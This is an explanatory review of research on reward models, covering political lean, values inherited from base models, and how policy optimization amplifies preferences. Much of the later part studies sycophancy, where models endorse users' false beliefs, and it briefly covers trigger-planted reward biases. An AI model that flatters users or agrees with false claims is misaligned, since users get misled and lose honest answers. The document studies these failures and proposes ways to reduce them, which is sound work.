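*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics with three open reward models, which gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. To test whether subjective preferences were responsible, the researchers trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using three sizes of Pythia model and four datasets. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations.

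They also checked the training data for political content, which made up at most about 2 percent of any dataset, and removed it before training. To check for differences in style, they trained a simple model on three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on one dataset, a set of facts written by language models, but not consistently on the other three. The bias therefore probably didn't come from explicit political labels, and style can explain only part of it. Some of it may not be an error, since a model that rewards accurate claims about the climate could favour the side that makes them more often. The reward models studied are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence of how a lean can arise than of how current ones score politics.

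### Which tests include the training labels

Comparing a reward model with survey respondents, correct answers or newly recruited judges can show that it has an unwanted preference, but cannot show whether its annotators shared that preference. The results from Yang and from Fein and colleagues have this limit. Song and colleagues compared scores only with other scores. Fulay and colleagues checked what the training data contained, which rules out some ways the model could have inherited its preference. Revel and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined the recorded choices, so they came closer to showing whether the annotators shared the model's preference. In the gender experiment, Gaebler and colleagues knew how much bias they had added to the labels.

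Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made another partial comparison in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. They trained a language model to write grading instructions that lead an AI judge to the same preferences as a given reward model. The instructions for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences favoured concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The instructions for one trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies put more weight on factual discipline. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't reflect values alone. A related method from Chen (2026) captured more than 90 percent of the behaviour of popular open reward models.

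Sodhi and colleagues also fitted instructions to the ordinary users' raw choices. These instructions were about 64 percent accurate on held-out pairs, compared with about 76 percent for instructions fitted to the reward model. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the choices. Finding out whether it also changed a tradeoff would require comparing what the two sets of instructions reward.

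The weighted criteria of Gaebler and colleagues allow a more exact version of this test. They fitted weights to rankings by three language models that had all followed the same written principles, including one against sycophancy. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma's rankings, near zero for Qwen's and negative for GPT-OSS's. These weights describe the labels, so to test a reward model, a researcher could train an ordinary one on the same rankings, simulate choices from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, and fit the weights to those choices.

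For the poem reviews, suppose the annotators' choices give weights of 1.0 for candour and 0.8 for kindness, while the reward model's simulated choices give 0.6 and 0.9. One unit of kindness makes up for 0.8 units of candour in the labels and 1.5 in the reward model, so the shift happened after labelling. If both ratios were 1.5, the reward model's tradeoff would have come from the labels. A difference between the ratios doesn't show what caused it, because reward models trained the same way on identical preference data can score values differently if they start from different base models, as Christian and colleagues found in their 2026 study of pretraining.

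## What a reward model takes from the language model it is built on

Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already been trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains. Before it sees any comparisons, the network already represents some answers as similar and others as different. Training on preferences corrects those representations where the comparisons are informative. But if annotators never had to choose between a candid and a kind review of a weak poem, the two reviews' scores depend partly on how the network represented them before that training. Two reward models could then fit the same comparisons equally well and still score the reviews differently.

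### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In 2025, Christian and colleagues found signs of such disagreement using a method they call *exhaustive token search*. They gave ten open reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, supplied every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the tokens by score. There were about 128,000 answers for a model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2.

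The clearest contrast was between two small models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

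Some oddities probably came from the preference data instead. Both models gave words for certain minority groups some of their lowest scores, perhaps because such words appear disproportionately in answers that annotators reject as harmful.

Across all ten models, having the same base model explained 27 percent of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. Little of this association remained once the researchers controlled for the models' places on the RewardBench leaderboard. The regression coefficient was 0.05 for the base model and 0.69 for the leaderboard. However, base model and leaderboard place are hard to separate in this sample, because three of the four Gemma-based models were in 2nd, 3rd and 5th place, and all six Llama-based models were between 10th and 20th.

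The reward models also tended to score common words higher. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative a word is, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" and in eight for the "worst thing". Annotators have no obvious reason to prefer common words, so they suspect that the base model's word probabilities influence the rewards.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

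To measure values, Christian and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated. It sorts words into two broad human concerns: *agency*, or achieving one's own goals (e.g. "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and *communion*, or forming and keeping relationships (e.g. "love", "family" and "friendship"). The dictionary contains many word stems, which the researchers completed by hand because an automatic search expanded "win" to "winter" and "wing".

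They tested ten leading reward models, again four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 prompts. In half the prompts they asked for the best thing and in half for the worst, varying the wording ("greatest" or "most good", "ever" or "of all time"). For each model and prompt, they ranked the words by reward and took the median rank of each category.

When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. This rules out the explanation that Llama-based models give agency words higher scores whatever the prompt.

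The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, were 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. With normally distributed values, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, so the groups overlap considerably. The Llama-based models also did not put agency above communion outright. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

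The researchers also used a dictionary of five moral concerns. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how the models score those words in general more than what the models treat as good.

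These were ready-made models, and the two groups differed in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The same difference before preference training

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the same prompts. In the instruction-tuned versions, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern, somewhat more weakly, so neither company's instruction tuning can have created the difference, although it may have strengthened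 it. It is unknown what in the pretraining produced it.

The researchers also computed the implicit reward that would turn one model into the other. They used the *mixture-weighted log ratio*, which multiplies the change in a token's log-probability by its average probability under the two models. Weighting by the second model's probability alone recovered the planted authority words equally well in their test. They chose the mixture because swapping the two models then only flips the sign of every score, which reverses the ranking.

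They applied it to 21 pairs, each matching one of three Gemma 2 models with one of seven Llama 3 models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the direction from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair. "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens in all 21 pairs, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17. The gap tended to grow with model size, for example in the scores for Llama 3.2 3B against the three Gemma models.

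| Compared with | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 |

The 21 pairs come from only ten related models, so they are not independent. The growth with size may also be partly an artefact of the score. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 20 percent of the time and a small Gemma model 1 percent of the time, which gives a score of 0.31. If a larger, more confident Gemma model gives that answer 0.01 percent of the time, the score rises to 0.76, although a user would hardly notice the change.

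### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, because they could change the base model and keep the comparisons, loss and settings the same. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. One pair of models learned from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. Others learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 of the comparisons in a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each one.

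During training on Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 steps, and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised them for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision". The Skywork comparisons evidently contained some information about how to rank such words, which brought the models' scores closer together without closing the gap.

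The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more (HH-RLHF has about 160,000). The estimate is rough because they appear to have trained only one model per setting. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the runs do not fully separate the effect of new comparisons from that of longer training. The Skywork run suggests that extra steps on the same data achieve little after a certain point.

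The estimate also doesn't carry over to other base models. When the researchers added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reward model built on it favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. On Skywork, its gap to the Llama-based model did not narrow, and may have widened, over 106,000 comparisons.

Even much more data may not remove the base model's influence. Another team trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on about 632,000 comparisons and then on Skywork, and the models still differed strikingly on agency and communion. But the team also used a *regularizer*, an extra term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text, and kept the base model's original output layer. Either choice could help preserve the base model's leanings. Finding out whether the regularizer is responsible, or whether the leanings persist without it, would require training on the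 same comparisons without the regularizer. Christian and colleagues' own runs were well below that scale, using at most an eighth of Unified Feedback's 850,000 comparisons.

The same doubt applies to the contrast between "love" and "freedom" from 2025, because both of those reward models belong to the regularized series.

### From one word to a whole answer

A reward model normally scores paragraphs, so a high score for the word "freedom" may be a poor guide to how it scores advice. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but report that the results held across all 54 prompts and that longer answers reproduce the pattern. The consistency across prompts shows that the result does not depend on a particular wording, but the prompts are all versions of two questions.

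The second reply relies on a search from the 2025 study. Nobody can score every possible sentence, so Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. It starts with a string of filler and repeatedly swaps in tokens that raise the reward. One of the highest-scoring long strings contained the phrase "authentic Love", and the best answers of two and three tokens were "LOVE" and "LIFE" with formatting marks. This suggests that the lean towards communion extends beyond single words. However, they searched only the small Gemma-based reward model, so the results cannot show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ on longer answers. The strings were also mostly ungrammatical, and no policy would normally write them.

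The raw scores are another reason for caution. In the Llama-based model from 2025, "freedom" scored 3.36 and "LOVE" in capitals scored 3.25, a difference that corresponds to annotators preferring "freedom" 53 percent of the time. Lower-case "love" scored 2.28, so capitalizing the word changed its score by about nine times the difference between "freedom" and "LOVE". The 2026 study mostly reports ranks, which don't show how large such differences are.

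Even a strong preference for a word would not determine how a reward model handles a conflict between values. Suppose a user has a job offer abroad and an ill parent at home. A model that ranks "freedom" above "love" might still give a higher score to the answer that recommends staying, because that answer covers the parent's needs in more detail. Abstract rankings are a poor guide to such choices, as Chiu and colleagues found for privacy. The one-word test is better at detecting differences between reward models than at predicting how either will score answers to the user's problem.

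The models the researchers trained were also small, and they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might erase more of the original model's influence. Christian and colleagues point out that the difference appears in ready-made reward models of up to 27 billion parameters and in language models of up to 70 billion. That is a good reason to think the difference exists in larger models, but it doesn't show how much preference data it would take to remove it.

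Every reward model in the controlled runs started from an instruction-tuned model, so these runs show the combined effect of pretraining and the company's later training. The evidence for linking the pattern to pretraining alone is that the word probabilities of the pretrained-only versions match it, but this does not prove where the reward models got it.

### Other habits that outlast fine-tuning

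No other team appears to have repeated the controlled reward-model experiment, but related work on language models offers evidence on whether later training erases what came before. The closest parallel is the dataset swap by Itzhak and colleagues, who used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well different groupings of the models matched their cognitive biases. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction dataset 0.028, and at random 0.014. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the instruction dataset, but even the groups by pretrained model were loose.

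A finer analysis, with a separate score for each test scenario, gave 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. Both values were significant, so the instruction data had a detectable effect of its own.

Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, and cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Across the biases, their versions correlated only moderately with the original fine-tuned models (0.49 and 0.59). But they found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned in full, so LoRA is less likely to explain the result. The biases they tested are errors of judgement, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, so their results are not direct evidence of how a model ranks legitimate principles.

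*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models given positive discussion of AI in pretraining remained better aligned than baselines after the same SFT and DPO.

Other results seem to point the other way. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is (C)". In four of five model families, the pretrained-only version did so at most 4 percent as often as the instruction-tuned one. In the fifth, Qwen, the model switched more often before tuning than after. They concluded that alignment tuning largely shapes this weakness.

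Three months later, however, three of the same researchers found that most pretrained-only models can barely answer questions in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026, *Many Biases, One Circuit*). In plain text, which both pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models can read, the pretrained-only models gave in often. Instruction tuning significantly reduced how often models gave in for four of six model families.

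They also fine-tuned a pretrained-only Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, it then gave in at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The 200 unrelated examples are unlikely to have taught the habit, so they probably extended an existing one to chat format. The results mostly concern multiple-choice questions, where giving in is easy to count, and the same mechanism played only a modest role in free-form answers.

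*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the alignment recipe, not the base architecture, determines which direction instruction tuning moves a model's values. This is compatible with reward models inheriting values from their base models, because two models can move in the same direction and stay equally far apart. In the Skywork run, the Llama-based and Gemma-based models moved in opposite directions without reaching the same values.

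### Whether the difference reaches a trained policy

Christian and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring tokens matter most for the policy that developers later train, but they did not train one. No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy against two reward models that differ only in their base and then compared the resulting values. The polite-speech study by Murthy and colleagues found lasting differences between policies built on different base models, but all its PPO runs used the same reward model.

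How much of the difference would reach the policy depends on its size in reward and on the optimization pressure. Suppose a Gemma-based reward model scores a warm answer 0.5 above an independent-minded one, and a Llama-based one scores it 0.5 below. With β at 1, a policy that initially gives each answer half the time would end up giving the warm one 62 percent of the time under the first reward model and 38 percent under the second. With β at 0.2, which here means a KL penalty five times as heavy, the figures would be 52 and 48 percent.

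One experiment with a planted preference suggests that much of a reward model's bias can be lost before it reaches the policy. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes reward models trained to favour a particular kind of answer whenever a trigger document is in the prompt. On two datasets, the reward bias was 0.48 and 0.53, and the corresponding signal in the trained policy was about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17 to 23 percent as large. That ratio depends on the scale of the rewards and on the KL penalty, so it is not a general rate. A preference inherited from the language model might also behave differently from a planted one, because it would affect many prompts, not only those with a trigger.

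Scores on a fixed set of answers cannot replace such an experiment. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such scores cannot distinguish a successful correction of a reward model from one that shifts the pressure onto another bias. In their training runs, a length penalty shortened a policy's answers as intended but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A developer who reduced a reward model's lean towards communion would likewise have to check what the policy does afterwards.

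Building the reward model on a different base is a remedy with its own drawback. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO worked significantly worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting points. In one example, the reward model came from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and the policy from Tulu, which another developer had fine-tuned from a pretrained Llama. The tests measured general performance, not values, but they give developers a reason to use the same base for both. Any lean in that base then affects the policy's starting point as well as its reward.

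## How policy optimization amplifies a preference

How often an assistant is kind instead of candid depends on the reward model, the policy's starting behaviour, and how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. A mild preference among annotators can become near-uniform behaviour even if the reward model matches them perfectly and the preference data has no errors.

### Why the best policy reweights the reference policy

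The optimal policy, as before, multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward. To see why, multiply the training objective by β, which does not change which policy is best. For one prompt, this gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\beta\, r(y) - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now write out the proposed solution, with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

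$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Taking logarithms shows that $\beta r(y)$ equals $\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Real training only approximates π*, because PPO runs for a limited time on a network of limited capacity.

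In the simplest case, every kind review of the weak poem has the same reward and every candid one has the same lower reward. Policy optimization then raises the log-odds of a kind review by β times the reward gap, which is 0.5 in the table.

| β | Share of kind reviews, starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 62% |
| 2 | 54% | 73% |
| 4 | 76% | 88% |
| 8 | 96% | 98% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62 percent of annotators prefer a kind review to a candid one. A policy that starts out writing kind reviews 30 percent of the time still writes them less often than annotators prefer them at β = 1 and β = 2, but much more often at β = 4. The two rates match at a β of about 2.7. The reward model is the same throughout, so a developer could get any of these policies from the same annotators by changing β.

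### When the policy reproduces the annotators' split

In the table, only a policy that starts from 50 percent and trains at β = 1 ends at the annotators' 62 percent. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study the general case. They call a policy *preference matching* if it gives each answer with probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

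For two answers, this is exactly the split that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Standard training produces it if β is 1 and the reference policy gives every possible answer the same probability. No usable language model does that, because most strings of words are nonsense. The reference policy's biases therefore carry over into the final policy.

Strong optimization pressure adds a second distortion. If 51 percent of annotators prefer one answer and nothing penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the policy that maximizes reward gives that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*, because the views of the other 49 percent disappear. With a KL penalty, the collapse is slower when annotators are more evenly divided. A 51–49 split gives a reward gap of only 0.04, so a policy that starts out neutral between the two answers gives the majority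 answer 60 percent of the time at β = 10 and 88 percent at β = 50. With a 62–38 split, it does so 98 percent of the time at β = 8.

Matching the split is not always desirable. If 62 percent of annotators recognize the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, the assistant still shouldn't get it wrong 38 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit the goal to prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. It is debatable whether a request for feedback on a poem qualifies, because how gently to mention forced rhymes is a matter of preference, but whether the poem has them is a matter of fact.

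The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of each answer's probability. In theory, this produces a preference-matching policy, but it also removes the penalty that kept the policy close to the reference policy and helped keep its text readable. With the small OPT-1.3B model, the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training.

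Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to text that resembles natural language. The KL divergence between the policy's choices and those implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, but the remaining divergence is considerable. Because this measure compares the policy with the reward model, it would not reveal a value tradeoff that the reward model had learned wrongly.

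### Shares can move further than exchange rates

A rise from 62 percent among annotators to 88 percent in the policy looks like a large shift in values. By the other measure of a tradeoff, the ratio of the weights on candour and kindness, there may be no shift at all. Optimization multiplies both of the reward's weights by β and adds them to whatever weights the reference policy had:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = (a_C + \beta w_C)\,\Delta C + (a_K + \beta w_K)\,\Delta K$$

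$a_C$ and $a_K$ describe the reference policy, and $w_C$ and $w_K$ describe the reward model. If the reference policy doesn't lean either way, the policy's exchange rate equals the reward model's at every β, and more optimization pressure only makes the policy apply that rate more consistently.

If the reference policy already favours one value over another, training starts from its exchange rate between them and moves the policy towards the reward model's rate. Suppose the reference policy gives candour a weight of 1.0 and kindness 0.5, while the reward model gives candour 0.5 and kindness 1.0. One unit of kindness then makes up for 0.5 units of candour before training, 1 unit at β = 1 and 1.5 units at β = 4. As β rises further, the rate approaches the reward model's rate of 2 but never passes it. On a conflict item where one review is a unit kinder and the other a unit more candid, the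 policy's share of kind reviews is 38 percent before training, 50 percent at β = 1 and 82 percent at β = 4, and it approaches 100 percent as β increases.

A developer who sees only the share of kind reviews might conclude that the policy gives more weight to kindness than the reward model does. To check, they would need to test the policy on items that vary in how much candour a kind review gives up, and find where it switches from kind reviews to candid ones.

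### The covariance theorem

Actual rewards vary within each group, because some kind reviews are well written and others are not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cover this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study when optimization makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of this kind of failure. The paper's main theorem, however, applies to any behaviour.

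Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under the optimized policy is the reference policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original average of $g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have higher exponential weights, on average, than the answers that don't. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

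$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the behaviour's original share, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers with and without it. In the poem example at β = 2, $m_1$ is 2.72, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.52. The shift is 0.24, which takes the share from 30 to 54 percent as before.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the reference policy writes a kind review half the time. If it writes one 1 percent of the time, the same reward gap and the same pressure raise the share to just 2.7 percent. A policy that almost always does something has little room to do it more, which may partly explain why preference training often adds little. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons between checkpoints of open models.

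When pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the shift simplifies to about

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus that of answers without it. With β at 0.2 and a gap of 0.5, the formula predicts that the share of kind reviews rises from 30 to 32.1 percent, which matches the exact result to one decimal place. The mean gap is much easier to estimate than $m_1$ and $m_0$ because a few extreme rewards affect it less.

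### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

A mean reward gap in favour of agreement has to come from somewhere. Shapira and colleagues trace it to what they call *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

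The average is over agreeing answers $y_1$ and correcting answers $y_0$ drawn from the reference policy. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model is trained on unlimited data, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference in reward, so $B$ equals the mean reward gap. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, provide no information about how the two groups compare.

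A win rate cannot replace the log-odds here. For example, a prompt might have ten equally common agreeing answers and one correcting answer. Nine of the agreeing answers each beat the correcting one in 60 percent of comparisons, and the tenth beats it in only 1 percent. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09, because the tenth answer's large negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine. Under very weak optimization pressure, the policy therefore becomes slightly less likely to agree. Once β exceeds about 0.1, it becomes more likely to agree, because enough probability moves away from the tenth answer and toward the nine that usually beat correction.

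The link between labels and reward also weakens if the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, as when developers pool annotators who disagree. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which $B$ was 0.32 in favour of agreement but the fitted reward model had a mean gap of −0.07. They also proved a limit on how far the two can diverge. If all the mixed-pair probabilities, actual and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by ε on average, then

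$$\bar r_1 - \bar r_0 \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities are between 10 and 90 percent and the average error is 3 percentage points, the correction is 0.33. A bias of 0.5, equivalent to a 62 percent preference for agreement on every pair, exceeds this correction and would guarantee a positive reward gap, but it would not if the average error were 5 percentage points.

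*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by researchers at Meta, roughly measures this bias in public datasets. An AI grader rated how strongly each answer validated the user, on a scale from 0 to 6. When two answers had different ratings, people preferred the more validating one about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), and 52 percent in Community Alignment. These figures include many cases where the user's claim was valid and annotators should prefer agreement.

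For false claims about moral or personal matters, annotators preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one in Chatbot Arena (by 23.4 percentage points) and HH-RLHF (by 3.4 points), but less often in Community Alignment (by 2.3 points). A reward model could therefore learn either to favor validating answers to such claims or to disfavor them, depending on which dataset it is trained on.

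Annotators may have preferred the more validating answers for other qualities, but optimization reinforces any trait that tends to accompany high rewards. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report a case where a bias spread from about a fifth of a model's answers to nearly all of them after preference training.

Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason annotators might favour answers that agree with false claims. People who write a prompt and then judge the answers may share the prompt's misconception. If so, having someone else judge the answers should produce a less sycophantic reward model. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

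### How strong pressure can reverse the direction

The mean reward gap predicts the direction of the shift only while optimization pressure is weak. As β grows, $e^{\beta r}$ weights the highest rewards more heavily, until a few answers with very high rewards outweigh all the ordinary ones.

Suppose every kind review gets a reward of 1, and candid reviews get 0, except for one in a hundred that is unusually perceptive and gets 3. The average reward is then 1 for kind reviews and 0.03 for candid ones. If the reference policy writes each type half the time, the share of kind reviews rises to 70 percent at β = 1. It then falls to 60 percent at β = 2 and 20 percent at β = 3, because the policy increasingly writes the rare perceptive reviews. If the roles were exchanged, optimizing against a reward model that favoured candour on average could produce a policy that mostly flatters.

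So a developer who tested the policy at one level of optimization pressure and then raised it could find that the tradeoff had changed direction. Reward distributions do have uneven tails in practice. Shapira and colleagues plotted the rewards for three randomly chosen prompts and found that those for agreeing and correcting answers were skewed to different degrees.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's answers with a reward no higher than that of $y$. If ties are negligible, choosing the best of N draws changes the frequency of the behaviour by exactly

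$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on the size of the reward differences. In the example, the best of 16 draws is a kind review 92 percent of the time, because 16 draws rarely include one of the outstanding candid reviews. Candid reviews are usually selected only with hundreds of draws, and at 500 draws the share of kind reviews falls to 8 percent. If the outstanding reviews earned a reward of 300 instead of 3, these percentages would stay the same, but the KL-regularized policy would switch to candour under far weaker optimization pressure. A tradeoff measured with a small N can therefore differ greatly from the one reinforcement learning produces with the same reward model.

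### Tests on questions with a false hint

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

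Mean reward was higher for agreement than for correction on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so optimization should make a policy less sycophantic there. An average over all prompts could hide both this decrease in sycophancy and the increase on prompts where agreement scores higher.

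The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in style as well as substance. Agreeing answers might sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Also, not every prompt contains a clear misconception. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue, and it is hard to call agreeing a serious error.

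Next, they divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model that had been through SFT but not preference training. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment shows that a gap measured on deliberately contrasting answers predicts what happens to the answers a model writes on its own, which is useful for checking a reward model before training. It could not have refuted the covariance formula for best-of-N, because the formula is a mathematical identity given the rewards of the sampled answers.

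The evidence about PPO is weaker. Shapira and colleagues found that a public checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic, over all prompts combined, than the SFT model it was trained from. They compared only this pair of models and did not vary the reward or the optimization pressure in the PPO run. The increase is also a little surprising, since the measured reward gaps favoured correction on most prompts. Perhaps the gaps that favoured agreement were larger, or the checkpoint was trained with a reward that favoured different responses.

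The Meta study includes a better-controlled training experiment, though AI judges supplied the reward. For each of 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, the researchers had Claude Opus write one set of grading instructions that emphasized the value and another that emphasized its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on each set with GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces answers that score above the average of several answers to the same prompt.

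| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge emphasized the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By step 250, all 20 differences were in the same direction. The starting model and training method were the same within each pair, so the contrast in instructions is the likely cause. The differences also grew over time, as expected if policy optimization amplifies a preference.

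The effect was still modest. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time under one set of instructions and 36.9 percent under the other. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, some differences were in the opposite direction.

### A penalty on agreement

If optimization amplifies agreement by a known factor, a developer can subtract enough reward to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose deducting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest sufficient deduction is

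$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

When rewards are constant within each group, λ equals the reward gap. In the poem example, deducting 0.5 from every kind review would keep their share at 30 percent at any β. Because each kind review loses the same amount, the policy would still learn to prefer the better-written ones. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one trained with this kind of deduction stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

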